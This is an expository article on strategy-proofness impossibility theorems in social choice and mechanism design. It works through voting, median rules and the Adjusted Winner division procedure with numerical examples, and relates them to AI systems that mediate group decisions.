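# What strategy-proofness impossibility theorems imply for AI systems that mediate between humans

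## Strategy-proofness and why it concerns any AI mediator

A procedure for collective choice is strategy-proof if nobody can ever get a better result by misstating what they want. Economists and philosophers have studied this property since about 1960, at first in elections, and most of their findings are negative. Except in some special circumstances, a strategy-proof procedure has to give the decision to one person, ignore much of what people want, or accept a result much worse for the group than the best one available.

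These findings matter for any AI mediator, meaning an AI system that takes the wishes of two or more people and chooses or proposes one outcome for them. A trip planner that picks one holiday for a group of friends is an AI mediator, and so is a program that divides goods between two people. Companies train language models on ratings from many people who disagree. Trading agents buy and sell for their owners, confidential mediators take input from two negotiators separately, and language models draft statements meant to represent a whole group. Personal feeds select posts based on clicks. Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, uses ratings from its contributors to decide which notes appear under a post. In all eight cases, people can choose what they say or do to influence the result.

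### Terms

A mechanism is any procedure that turns what people say or do into a joint outcome. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* page on the 2007 economics prize traces the idea to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. An election fits this description, and so does a conversation with an AI that ends in a hotel booking.

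A person's preference is their ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst. The domain is the set of preferences that a rule must handle. If friends may rank four destinations in any order, the domain contains 24 rankings. A strategy is dominant for someone if it serves them at least as well as any other strategy, whatever other people do. A rule that asks people for their preferences is strategy-proof if telling the truth is a dominant strategy for everyone, whichever preference in the domain they have.

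Manipulation here means getting a better outcome by misreporting one's own preferences. The term implies no blame. It also excludes persuading an AI mediator with arguments and hijacking it with hidden instructions, which raise separate problems.

An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Welfare is the sum or average of everyone's utility, which assumes that utility can be compared between people. Efficiency is the weaker requirement. For example, giving all the goods to one person who wants every item is efficient, because any change would make her worse off, but welfare may be very low. A rule is dictatorial if it always follows the preferences of one fixed person. Such a rule is trivially strategy-proof, because the dictator gets her favourite outcome by reporting it truthfully, and nobody else's report affects the result.

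### One manipulation under the Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule that awards points by position. With four options, first place earns 3 points, second 2, third 1 and last 0, and the option with the highest total wins. Suppose three friends let an assistant use this rule to choose among trips A, B, C and D. Two rank the trips A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. If all three are honest, A beats B by 8 points to 7.

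The third friend prefers trip B, so she reports the ranking B, C, D, A. Trip B keeps its 7 points, A falls to 6, and B wins. She ranks C and D above A only to lower A's score, not because her opinion of them has changed. Moving A only to third place would have left the two trips tied at 7.

| Reports | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three honest | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Third friend reports B, C, D, A | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
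| The other two also report A, C, D, B | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The last row shows what happens if the other two anticipate this and bury B the same way. Trip C, which all three honestly rank third, now ties for first.

The lie can also backfire. If the other two had ranked the trips C, A, B, D and A, C, B, D, the third friend would have got A, her second choice, by reporting honestly, while the same false report would have made C win. Her best report depends on what the others report, so she has no dominant strategy.

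She does need to know or guess how the others will vote, but the arithmetic is then easy. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* (Conitzer and Walsh) describes a method that works for the Borda count and many other rules. She puts the option she wants first, then fills each next place with any option that still leaves hers winning. She can do this with a pencil, or an AI assistant can do it for her. It would be rash to rely on voters not knowing each other's votes, which *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) compares to relying on obscurity for computer security.

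Conitzer and Walsh give several reasons why manipulation matters even if everyone is free to do it. A widely liked option can lose because people expect it to lose, and afterwards nobody learns how popular it was. People who know less about the other voters cast less effective votes. Even if everyone manipulates equally well, they spend effort that the group would be better off saving. For an AI mediator that learns from past reports, the loss of information may be the most lasting harm.

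### The revelation principle

The Borda count is only one of many rules, and an AI mediator could use something far more elaborate, such as several rounds of questions, private hints, or a negotiation among software agents. The revelation principle, in the version that applies to strategy-proofness, removes the need to examine these designs one at a time.

1. Take any mechanism, however complicated, in which each person has a dominant strategy for every preference they might hold.
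2. Build a second mechanism that asks people only for their preferences. It looks up the dominant strategy that goes with each reported preference and plays that strategy in the original mechanism.
3. If everyone reports honestly, the second mechanism produces the same outcome as the first.
4. Suppose someone could gain by reporting a false preference. The second mechanism would then be playing some other strategy for her in the original mechanism, and that strategy would be doing better than her dominant one. By the definition of dominance this cannot happen, so honesty is a dominant strategy in the second mechanism.

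Let *g* be the original mechanism, and let σᵢ(Pᵢ) be person *i*'s dominant strategy when their preference is Pᵢ. The second mechanism is *v*(P₁, …, Pₙ) = *g*(σ₁(P₁), …, σₙ(Pₙ)).

The revelation principle is mainly useful here for extending impossibility results. If no strategy-proof rule that simply asks people for their preferences can achieve a goal, then no mechanism of any kind can achieve it in dominant strategies.

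A second version of the principle uses a weaker standard, equilibrium, which requires only that honesty be each person's best choice on average, given their beliefs about the others and assuming the others are honest too. Roger Myerson shared the 2007 prize partly for developing it. In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) explains the proof by imagining a trustworthy mediator who hears everyone in confidence, works out the lies each would have told in the original procedure, and acts on them. Lying to this mediator is pointless, because the mediator already uses the lies each person would have chosen.

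The limits remain under the weaker standard. In Myerson's example, an object is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller and either $100 or $20 to a buyer. Each value is equally likely, and only its owner knows it. If a mediator sets the price halfway between the two reported values, a seller with value $0 can expect a profit of $30 from reporting honestly and $45 from claiming $80. Among plans that treat the two sides alike and keep both honest, even the one that most often produces a sale has a 1/12 probability of missing one that would have benefited both. No other way of bargaining that treats them alike can do better in equilibrium, because some honest plan would produce the same outcomes.

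Both versions have a practical weakness. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the honest mechanism need not be simple, fast or even computable. Conitzer and Walsh add that the principle assumes people calculate perfectly, and that some mechanisms that reward lying do better than any honest one when people cannot work out which lie to tell. AI assistance tends to close this gap in the argument, because an assistant can do the calculating.

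### Free text, interviews and inferred preferences

People can misreport their preferences to an AI mediator even when it doesn't use ballots. An assistant that chats with each friend in a group never asks for a ranking, but a friend can still misstate what they want in order to influence the outcome.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard ruled this out before anyone built such an assistant. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) derives his result on voting from a more general theorem about game forms. A game form "makes an outcome depend on individual actions of some specified sort" (quoted in Vlek, 2009, *Allan Gibbard*), and Gibbard called those actions strategies. Anything people can vary to influence the outcome is a strategy, including a typed paragraph, an answer in an interview, a show of enthusiasm, a click or a silence.

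Suppose a language model reads a paragraph from each of the same three friends, turns it into a ranking and applies the Borda count. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a roughly similar form of feedback, in which a language model converts free comments into formal preferences. The third friend writes that B would be wonderful, that C and D would both be fine, and that A would make her miserable. The model reads this as B, C, D, A, and trip B wins. A model that weighs the paragraphs without an explicit voting rule is harder to predict, but the theorem still applies because it requires only that the model turn paragraphs into trips.

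Free text does make it harder to define a lie. As Vlek notes, a game form does not by itself settle which message is honest, so someone has to supply that standard. The standard is obvious for a ranking but not for prose, where emphasis and omission shade into misstatement by degrees. Applied to free text, Gibbard's theorem therefore means that, with three or more possible outcomes and no dictator, somebody will sometimes have no message that is best whatever the others write. Even people who would never state a falsehood are then unsure how strongly to put their case.

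People can also manipulate a system that infers their preferences from behaviour. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, lists strategic behaviour among the reasons why choices need not reveal what people want. Someone who knows that a system learns from her clicks can choose what she clicks to influence it. Inference avoids the theorem only where it relies on evidence that people cannot influence, which makes it a kind of verification.

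A last option is to let the AI strategise for its user, so that the user can safely be honest with it. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) treats AI proxies as the revelation principle put into practice and asks when it pays to describe oneself honestly to one's own proxy. The most a user can gain by misdescribing herself is the gap between what the proxy achieves when she is honest and the best it could achieve under any description. Honesty is optimal exactly when this gap is zero. In one of Dube's examples, a proxy caps its bids at 40 percent of the stated value although the best bid is half the true value, so the user does best to overstate her value by a quarter. Dube averages the gap over what the other participants might do. Requiring it to be zero whatever they do amounts to requiring strategy-proofness, which brings back all the limits that the proxy was supposed to avoid.

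### What the theorems assume

The details differ from theorem to theorem, but the basic versions share most of the following assumptions.

1. Nobody can verify preferences. Each person can report any preference in the domain, and the mediator cannot tell a false report from a true one.
2. At least three outcomes are possible. With only two, majority voting is strategy-proof, because a false vote can only swing the result towards the option the voter likes less.
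3. The domain is rich. For voting this usually means that people may rank the options in any order.
4. There are no payments. With money available, some rules become strategy-proof. In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is always best. Myerson's buyer and seller show that money does not solve everything.
5. Chance plays no part in the choice.

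Designers most often try to relax the third assumption. Conitzer and Walsh give the standard case, in which the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. Choosing the median of the favourites is then strategy-proof. They also warn that a mediator cannot make people's preferences fit this pattern by rejecting reports that don't, which would only force people to misreport. A narrower domain helps some rules much more than others. *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count* finds that if the Borda count is strategy-proof on a domain that is rich in the paper's technical sense, that domain contains only as many rankings as there are options. For the four trips, that means 4 of the 24 possible rankings.

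Language models usually produce their answers by random sampling, so an AI mediator may well violate the fifth assumption, but the randomness helps little. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) proved that with ranked ballots, every strategy-proof rule is a lottery over two kinds of rule, those that depend on a single voter's ballot and those that restrict the result to a fixed pair of options. If the outcome must also be efficient and there are at least three options, the only strategy-proof method is to pick a dictator at random.

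### If the mediator can verify what it is told

If the first assumption fails completely and the mediator can check every report, misreporting is impossible and the mediator can use any rule. In real cases, the mediator can check only some reports. An assistant with access to someone's calendar and bank balance can confirm that she is busy in May or cannot spend more than $500, but not that she prefers mountains to museums.

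Partial checks are still useful. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (2018) studies how much checking is needed to replace the payments that some rules would normally need to keep people honest. In some allocation problems, it is enough to prevent people from overstating what a good is worth to them.

The revelation principle can also fail under partial verification, a point that *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) credits to Green and Laffont in 1986. Consider a planner that assigns hikers to a hard or an easy route. Everyone wants the hard one, and the planner wants to keep only beginners off it. Beginners can pass for intermediate hikers but not for experts, while intermediate hikers can pass for experts. If the planner gives the hard route to people who say they are intermediate, beginners will say so. If it reserves the hard route for people who say they are experts, intermediate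 hikers will say so and beginners can't, so the planner gets the assignment it wanted, but only because the intermediate hikers lie.

An impossibility proved for mechanisms in which people report honestly therefore may not hold for other mechanisms. Finding the best of these may be hard. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that the search is NP-hard where the revelation principle fails, even when there are only two outcomes and everyone prefers the same one. This means that no known method solves the problem efficiently in all cases. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) recovers a version of the principle for settings with AI agents by specifying which false reports each type of participant can make. Checking facts can give an AI mediator more workable rules to choose from, but the impossibility theorems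 still apply to what people report about their tastes.

### Three families of limits

Three kinds of limits apply when nobody can check the preferences people report. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that a voting rule that chooses among three or more possible outcomes, and accepts every ranking of them, is either dictatorial or open to manipulation. Results by James Schummer and others show that, when the range of possible preferences is broad enough, a strategy-proof and efficient rule for dividing goods between two people must let one of them dictate the division. Theorems on welfare approximation cap the share of the best achievable welfare that a strategy-proof rule can guarantee in the worst case.

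## A trip planner for groups and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The Travel Decision Forum was a prototype from the early 2000s that helped three people agree on what they wanted from a joint holiday, even if they were never online at the same time. Jameson, Baldes and Kleinbauer describe it in *Two Methods for Enhancing Mutual Awareness in a Group Recommender System*. Each member filled in a form, rating features such as saunas and tennis courts on a scale from "don't want it" to "want it". When a member logged on, a program called the mediator proposed compromise ratings for one group of features at a time. Two animated characters stood in for the absent members. In the simplest setting, a character accepted a proposal if it was close enough to its member's ratings, and the member decided in advance how close that had to be. Once both characters and the online member had accepted, the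 compromise became part of a joint profile that could guide a search for trips.

Members could look at each other's ratings before entering their own. Jameson, in *More Than the Sum of Its Members*, points out that this makes manipulation easy if the mediator averages the ratings. In his example, Ritchie and Tina want a sauna and Claudia doesn't care. If she pretends to hate saunas, she pulls the average down, and the group may end up with a hotel that has something she does want. The mediator could instead use the median, which for three people is the middle rating. Ritchie and Tina both rate saunas higher than Claudia does, so lowering her rating doesn't change the median.

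Jameson showed a screenshot of the form to 22 technically minded students and asked them to rate hotel features. Very few felt inclined to manipulate their ratings, or suspected that their friends would, but most said they would worry about manipulation in a group with less trust. Because these answers concern a hypothetical holiday, better evidence comes from a gym that used MusicFX, a system that chose background music to suit the tastes of whoever was exercising. An early version dropped any genre that someone present hated, so some members forced a change of music by switching their rating of the current genre to "hate".

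The students also shifted their ratings towards the hypothetical companion's, and explained that they wanted to avoid needless disagreement. Some of these shifts can be sincere, since tennis courts are more attractive if a friend wants to play. Others hide what people want, even though nobody is trying to benefit by making a friend worse off.

Jameson tested parts of the Forum in small studies and demonstrations, but did not settle how well the whole system would work for real groups. He concluded that manipulation-resistant rules were useful in fewer situations than the shared rating form, which people consistently liked.

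### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The Forum's median works on one scale at a time. Whole trips have no natural order, and people may rank them in any way. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this makes a good strategy-proof rule impossible. *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny 2001) gives a version that amounts to the following.

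Let *A* be a finite set of at least three options. Let *f* be a rule that picks one option from *A* for every combination of strict rankings that a group of people might report. If *f* is strategy-proof, and every option in *A* wins for at least one combination of rankings, then *f* is dictatorial.

The theorem assumes that every option can win, because a rule could otherwise avoid the result by ignoring all but two options and holding a majority vote between them. For any non-dictatorial rule that meets this condition, there is at least one combination of rankings at which somebody gains by lying. The theorem does not show that such combinations are common, or that the person who could gain will recognise one.

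A dictator is sometimes acceptable in practice. Let's Browse, an early system that recommended web pages to people browsing together, was designed largely on the assumption that one of them controlled the pointing device. Many groups of friends also leave the booking to one organiser. But a dictator will not satisfy people who use a planner because they want everyone's wishes to count.

### The proof

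Reny's proof starts with two facts about any rule that meets the theorem's conditions.

The rule is monotonic, meaning that if trip A wins and people then change their rankings without moving any other trip from below A to above it, A still wins. Suppose one friend changes her ranking from P to P′ in this way and the winner changes from A to B. She must prefer A to B under P, because otherwise she could gain by falsely reporting P′. No trip has overtaken A, so she also prefers A to B under P′. But then, if P′ were her true ranking, she would get B by being honest and A by reporting P, which cannot happen under a strategy-proof rule. If several friends change their rankings, the argument applies to each in turn.

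The rule is also unanimous, meaning that a trip wins if everyone ranks it first. A wins for some combination of rankings. If everyone then moves A to the top, A still wins because the rule is monotonic, and it keeps winning however people rearrange the trips below it.

The rest of the proof finds a pivotal person and shows that she is a dictator. Suppose three friends all start with the ranking A, C, B, so that A wins. One after another, they move B to the top. The winner cannot change until B overtakes A in somebody's ranking. At that point only B can replace A, because if C won, C would still win if A and B were swapped back. When everyone ranks B first, B wins. The winner must therefore switch from A to B when one of the friends moves B above A. Suppose it is the second friend. Rows 1 and 2 of the table show the rankings just before and after the switch.

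| Row | First friend | Second friend | Third friend | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C | A, B, C | A, C, B | A |
| 2 | B, A, C | B, A, C | A, C, B | B |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, A, C | C, A, B | B |
| 4 | B, C, A | A, B, C | C, A, B | A |
| 5 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, A, B | A |
| 6 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, B, A | A |

- From row 2 to row 3, the first and third friends move A down. Nothing overtakes B, so B still wins.
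- In row 4, the second friend puts A back above B. Only A and B have swapped places, so one of them wins. If it were B, then B would also win in row 1, because the two rows differ only in how the first and third friends order A and C. But A wins in row 1, so A wins here too.
- In row 5, C moves above B in two of the rankings. Nothing overtakes A, so A still wins.
- In row 6, the third friend moves B above A, so again either A or B wins. Everyone ranks C above B. If B won, it would still win after everyone moved C to the top, and the rule would not be unanimous. So A wins.

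In row 6 the second friend gets trip A although both of the others rank it last. We can turn row 6 into any other combination in which she ranks A first without moving any trip above A in anyone's ranking, so A wins whenever she ranks it first. The same argument shows that for every other trip there is someone who can always get it by ranking it first. This must be the same person each time, since otherwise two people could rank different trips first and both trips would have to win. The second friend therefore always gets her first choice, which makes her a dictator.

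With more people, everyone who moves B up before the pivotal person takes the role of the first friend, and everyone after her takes the role of the third. The same ideas work for additional trips. Nipkow (2009), in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, derived the theorem in a formal logic, with a computer checking each step.

### Gibbard's theorem for any procedure

The Forum did more than apply a voting rule, since members could reject proposals, make their own and give instructions to their characters. Gibbard's more general theorem, about game forms, covers procedures like this as long as they involve no chance. In the definitions Vlek sets out, a game form is straightforward if every player has a dominant strategy for every preference they might hold. A player is a dictator if, for every possible outcome, she has a strategy that produces it whatever the others do. Gibbard proved that every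 straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator.

The general theorem follows from the one about rankings, by the construction used for the revelation principle.

1. Take a straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes. Let a program ask everyone for a ranking and play their dominant strategies for them. The result is a strategy-proof voting rule.
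2. This rule can produce every outcome that the game form can. Take any actions that lead to outcome *x*, and suppose that everyone ranks *x* first. Replace their actions with their dominant strategies, one person at a time. No replacement can make its owner worse off, so the outcome remains *x*.
3. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the voting rule has a dictator.
4. She is also a dictator in the game form. Suppose she plays her dominant strategy for a ranking with *x* first, but some actions by the others lead to *y*. Give the others rankings with *y* first and replace their actions as before. The outcome remains *y*, although the voting rule should now pick *x*. This is a contradiction, so the others cannot stop her from getting *x*.

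Using the median in the Forum's mediator therefore does not make the whole system strategy-proof. Tina can tell her character to accept only proposals very close to her own ratings, and wait for the others to give way. One setting in Jameson's system let a character talk as if its owner cared more about the other members than she really did. So a designer who wants to rule out manipulation has to examine everything users can do, as well as the formula that combines their ratings.

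### Single-peaked preferences and the median

The best-known way around the theorem is to allow only single-peaked preferences. Someone with such preferences over tax rates, for example, has a favourite rate, called the peak, and likes other rates less the further they lie from it in either direction. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) gives the standard definition, which doesn't specify how a person compares options on opposite sides of her peak. Someone whose ideal budget is $300 may prefer $500 to $200, or the reverse.

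Suppose five friends want to spend $100, $200, $300, $500 and $900 on a trip. The mean is $400 and the median is $300. If the last friend says $2,000 instead of $900, the mean rises to $620, which is closer to what she wants. She could bring it to exactly $900 by saying $3,400. The median, however, stays at $300 unless she names a figure below $300, which would move it further from the $900 she wants. The same reasoning applies to everyone else, so the median is strategy-proof. It also beats every other budget in a majority vote. Against any higher figure, for example, the three friends who want to spend $300 or less all prefer $300.

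Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules for single-peaked preferences that ask only for people's peaks and treat everyone alike. For *n* people, he found that the efficient and strategy-proof ones all add *n* − 1 fixed votes to the real ones and take the median of the whole list. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, call these fixed votes phantom voters. Among these rules, the designer can choose only the fixed votes, and has to do so before anyone reports.

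For the five friends there are four fixed votes:

- With two at the bottom of the scale and two at the top, they cancel out and the result is the ordinary median, $300.
- With all four at the bottom, the lowest budget wins. This suits a group that does not want anyone to pay more than they can afford.
- With all four at $200, the group spends $200 unless all five want to spend more or all five want to spend less.

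If efficiency isn't required, Moulin's rules use *n* + 1 fixed votes. For a group of five, six fixed votes between $250 and $600 would keep the result in that range even if everyone wanted to spend $100.

### What the median costs

Making a rule resistant to manipulation can lower welfare. In *Evaluation of Automatically Designed Mechanisms*, Jameson, Hackl and Kleinbauer calculated how well several rules would serve three people who each give one of five ratings. One rule was an average that one person manipulates after seeing the other two ratings. A score of 0 would mean that everyone always got their favourite rating.

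| Rule | Score if dissatisfaction is proportional to distance | Score if large distances count disproportionately |
|---|---|---|
| Average, everyone honest | −0.68 | −0.87 |
| Average, one person manipulates | −0.70 | −0.98 |
| Median | −0.59 | −1.00 |
| Computer-designed rule | −0.59 | −0.96 |

When dissatisfaction is proportional to distance, the median does best because it minimises the total distance from people's favourites. When large distances count for more, the median does slightly worse than an average that someone is manipulating. In both cases, the average spreads dissatisfaction more evenly, with or without the manipulator. But the calculation allows for only one manipulator and leaves out the effort of manipulating and the damage to trust. The calculation supports using a plain average more among friends than among strangers.

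The computer-designed rules came from a method by the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm. A designer tells a program which preferences are possible, how likely each is, and how much utility each outcome gives. The program then searches for the rule with the best expected score among those under which honesty is always optimal. The method avoids the impossibility because the list of possible preferences is short, with only five per person in these calculations.

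The resulting rules can be hard to defend to users. One rule for two people gave a result of 4 when the first person's rating was 4 and the second's was 5, but a result of 5 when the ratings were swapped. Others chose at random with probabilities such as 0.9594. People may also be able to manipulate such a rule if their utilities differ slightly from those the designer entered. In one three-person setting, though, the program arrived at exactly the median.

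### Several features at once

A planner can set each feature of a trip separately, at the median of what the group's members want. Suppose three friends are dividing spare money among a hiking guide, a boat and a cooking course, and each wants to spend all of it on a different one. Their ideal points are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two of the three want to spend nothing on each activity, so the medians are (0, 0, 0) and the group does none of them. An equal split, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), is closer to all three ideal points, at a distance of about 0.82 instead of 1. If the friends judge plans by this distance, taking the medians is strategy-proof but inefficient.

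There is little room for a better rule. *Strategy-proof Location on a Network* (Schummer and Vohra, 2001) describes a result by Kim Border and James Jordan. If people judge each feature independently and prefer outcomes closer to their ideal, a strategy-proof rule that can produce every outcome must apply a median-type rule to each feature separately. Such a rule can't let one friend give up the boat in return for the guide. Lin Zhou proved an impossibility theorem for a much larger class of preferences over several features.

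Real trips also bundle features, because only certain combinations are for sale. Suppose only two hotels are available, one with a sauna and one with tennis courts, and the planner picks the one whose feature has the higher median rating. On a scale from −2 to +2, Tina gives the sauna +2, Ritchie gives it −2, and Claudia honestly gives it +1. Claudia gives tennis +2 and the other two give it 0. The medians are +1 for the sauna and 0 for tennis, so the group gets the sauna. If Claudia instead gives the sauna −2, its median falls to −2 and she gets the tennis hotel, which she prefers. Jameson describes the Forum's median as nonmanipulable, which is true of a single rating but not necessarily of the trip the group books.

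### Meeting times around the clock

Even when a group is choosing only a single feature, people can gain by misreporting their preferences if the feature's values form a circle. Schummer and Vohra give the example of choosing a meeting time, where people like a time less the further it is around the clock from their favourite. Suppose three colleagues on different continents prefer 1:00, 10:00 and 23:00, and an assistant cuts the clock at midnight and takes the median, 10:00. That is eleven hours from the favourite of the colleague who prefers 23:00. If she says 1:00 instead, the median becomes 1:00, which is two hours from her favourite.

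Cutting the clock at a different hour does not help. Schummer and Vohra prove that on a circle, every strategy-proof rule that can choose any point is dictatorial. On any short stretch of the circle, such a rule must work like a median with fixed votes. But these stretches overlap, and the rules on them are consistent only if the same person decides on every stretch.

They also study networks of roads. Median-type rules still work if the roads branch but never form a loop. If there are loops, one person has to dictate on the loops and on any road between them. In a city with a ring of roads at its centre and suburbs branching off it, that person can choose an exact place in the centre or name a suburb, in which case the others can help decide where in it to meet.

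An assistant can avoid the problem if everyone needs a time between 9:00 and 17:00. These hours cover less than half the clock, so distance works as it does on a line and the median is strategy-proof again.

### When a planner can assume single-peaked preferences

The assumption is most plausible when the options differ in only one quantity. Weymark mentions the amount of a public good and political candidates on a left–right spectrum, both of which he traces to the economist Duncan Black. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) considers it natural for the location of a school or hospital, which people want nearby. For a trip, the assumption may hold for the length of stay or the departure time within one day. It may not hold for the distance to a nightclub, because light sleepers have a least favourite location and prefer places further from it. Economists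 call such preferences single-dipped.

Price is a less certain case than it looks, because different prices often buy different kinds of trip. Suppose the friend with the $900 budget wants a good hotel, would happily go camping for $200, and hates the $300 hostel. If everyone reports honestly, the median is still $300. If she says $200 instead, the five reports become $100, $200, $200, $300 and $500, and the median falls to $200, which she prefers. Jameson and colleagues wrote that the median presupposes only that the rating a person gives is her favourite, but this example shows that it needs more than that.

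The wrong assumption can also lead to a bad choice even when everyone is honest. Here three of the five friends prefer $200 to the median of $300. If preferences can take any form, the median may be the last choice of everyone except the one person whose favourite it is. A planner that asks only for favourites cannot detect this.

Asking for complete rankings would reveal the problem, but the planner must respond to it carefully. If it switches to another rule whenever the rankings are not single-peaked, people can influence which rule it uses by changing their rankings. If it rejects such rankings, it forces some people to lie, as Conitzer and Walsh warned. It is safer to rely on evidence from earlier decisions, such as past trips, and to fix the order of the options before anyone reports their preferences.

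A slightly broader assumption would not solve the problem either. Schummer and Vohra expect the impossibility to return for any significantly larger class of preferences, consistent with earlier results for options on a line.

One exception does limited damage, however. Honesty is still the best strategy for every friend whose own preferences are single-peaked, whatever the others want or report. The friend who would rather camp can move the median only between $200 and $300, the two middle budgets of the other four, whereas she could move the mean as far as she liked.

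## Dividing goods between two people and Schummer's theorems

Friends who travel together all get the same trip, but when two people divide goods, each may care only about their own share. A mediator can also assume that both prefer more to less. These assumptions restrict preferences to a much narrower domain than the set of all rankings, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply directly. Even so, an efficient and strategy-proof rule must be dictatorial.

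This section uses the example of Adjusted Winner, a procedure that Steven Brams and Alan Taylor devised for divorces, inheritances and similar disputes. According to NYU's *Adjusted Winner* page, each party secretly spreads 100 points over the goods, and a mediator or computer then calculates the division. An AI assistant could easily run the procedure, and some confidential mediators collect negotiators' preferences in the same 100-point form.

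1. Each good goes to the person who gave it more points.
2. The mediator adds up what each person has received, using that person's own points.
3. If the totals differ, the person with more hands goods over, starting with the one for which the ratio between the two people's points is closest to 1.
4. The transfer stops when the totals are equal. This may mean splitting a good, but never more than one.

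Suppose Ann gives 60 points to the house, 25 to the piano and 15 to the car, while Bob gives them 50, 10 and 40. Ann first gets the house and the piano, for 85 points, and Bob gets the car, for 40. The ratio of Ann's points to Bob's is 1.2 for the house and 2.5 for the piano, so Ann gives up part of the house. When Bob has 41% of it, both have about 60 points. They could sell the house and give Bob 41% of the money.

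If both are honest, the result is efficient, because the order of the transfers leaves no exchange that would help both. Each person also gets at least 50 of their own points. Splitting every good in half would give both exactly 50, so an efficient division with equal totals can't give them less.

### Manipulating Adjusted Winner

Now suppose there are only two goods, A and B. Ann values A at 60 points and B at 40, while Bob values A at 40 and B at 60. If both are honest, each gets their preferred good and 60 points.

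If Ann instead reports 45 points for A and 55 for B, she still gets A and Bob still gets B, but she appears to have only 45 points against his 60. To equalise the totals, the mediator gives her a share *q* of B such that 45 + 55*q* = 60(1 − *q*), which makes *q* about 13%. Both then appear to have 52.2 points, but what Ann receives is really worth 65.2 to her.

| Ann's report (A, B) | Bob's report (A, B) | What Ann gets | True value to Ann | True value to Bob |
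|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40 | 40, 60 | A | 60 | 60 |
| 45, 55 | 40, 60 | A and 13% of B | 65.2 | 52.2 |
| 41, 59 | 40, 60 | A and 16% of B | 66.4 | 50.4 |
| 39, 61 | 40, 60 | 83% of B | 33.1 | 50.4 |
| 45, 55 | 55, 45 | B | 40 | 40 |

Ann does best by giving A just enough points to win it. If she gives it two points too few, she loses A and gets about half as much value as before. In the last row, Bob uses the same strategy, and each gets the good they want less.

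The gain from misreporting can be much larger. Suppose Ann values the house at 99 and the savings at 1, while Bob values each at 50. If she is honest, she has to give Bob about a third of the house, and both get 66.4 points. If she reports 51 and 49, she keeps 99% of the house, which is worth 98 points to her, and Bob gets 50.5.

Bob still gets more than half by his own valuation, but much less than if Ann had been honest too. An honest person always gets at least half, whatever the other one reports. Ann needs a good guess at Bob's points to gain from misreporting hers. Secrecy makes guessing harder, though it probably protects strangers better than a couple who have lived together for twenty years.

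### From Hurwicz to Schummer

A series of theorems shows that no change to Adjusted Winner can make it strategy-proof without giving up efficiency or handing everything to one person.

In 1972 Leonid Hurwicz proved that when two people can trade goods they own, no rule can be strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational all at once. A rule is individually rational if nobody ends up worse off than if they had not taken part. But this condition matters less when two heirs divide an estate that neither owns yet, so a rule without it could still be useful.

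Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Eric Maskin dropped that requirement in 1979 and found that only dictatorial rules remained. Ju (2001) points out in *Strategy-Proofness versus Efficiency in Exchange Economies* that their argument relied on allowing discontinuous preferences, under which a tiny change in someone's share can matter a great deal. Lin Zhou's 1991 paper, *Inefficiency of Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms in Pure Exchange Economies*, reached the same conclusion without allowing such preferences.

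Zhou's domain was still large, and his proof used some unusual preferences from it. James Schummer therefore studied much smaller domains. One contained only linear preferences, under which each additional unit of a good is always worth the same to a person. These are the preferences that Adjusted Winner's points describe. In his dissertation, *Strategy-proof Allocation for Restricted Economic Domains* (Schummer, 1997), he proved that even on this domain, every efficient and strategy-proof rule for two people always gives everything to the same person.

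Adjusted Winner is efficient and has no dictator, so it must be manipulable. By the revelation principle, the same is true of any other efficient procedure that sometimes gives both people something. Ju later proved the same result for several other domains, such as those where people discount future consumption and many cases of risk sharing.

### The idea of Schummer's proof

Ann and Bob can divide two goods, A and B, using any rule that is efficient and strategy-proof. Each has 100 points to split between the goods. Ann gives *a* points to A, Bob gives *b* points to A, and each gives the rest to B. Each of them values both goods.

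1. If *a* is greater than *b*, an efficient division can't give Ann some of B and Bob some of A, because they would both gain by trading. So Ann must have all of A, or Bob must have all of B. The efficient divisions therefore form a path. At its start Ann has nothing. Along it she gets more and more of A, and once she has all of A, more and more of B.
2. Ann prefers to be further along this path whatever her exact points are, and Bob prefers the opposite. If one of them could move the outcome along the path by changing their report, they would sometimes have a reason to lie. The rule must therefore choose the same division, *x*, whenever *a* is greater than *b*. For the same reason, it must choose one division, *y*, whenever *a* is less than *b*.
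3. Now let *a* equal *b*. By giving A slightly more or fewer points, either person could get *x* or *y* instead of the actual outcome. Since the rule is strategy-proof, neither of them can prefer *x* or *y* to it. But two people with identical points always share exactly 100 points between them, so if the outcome were better than *x* for one of them, it would be worse for the other. Both must therefore be indifferent between the outcome, *x* and *y*.
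4. This holds for every value that *a* and *b* can share. If *x* and *y* were different divisions, Ann could be indifferent between them for at most one value of *a*. So *x* and *y* are the same.
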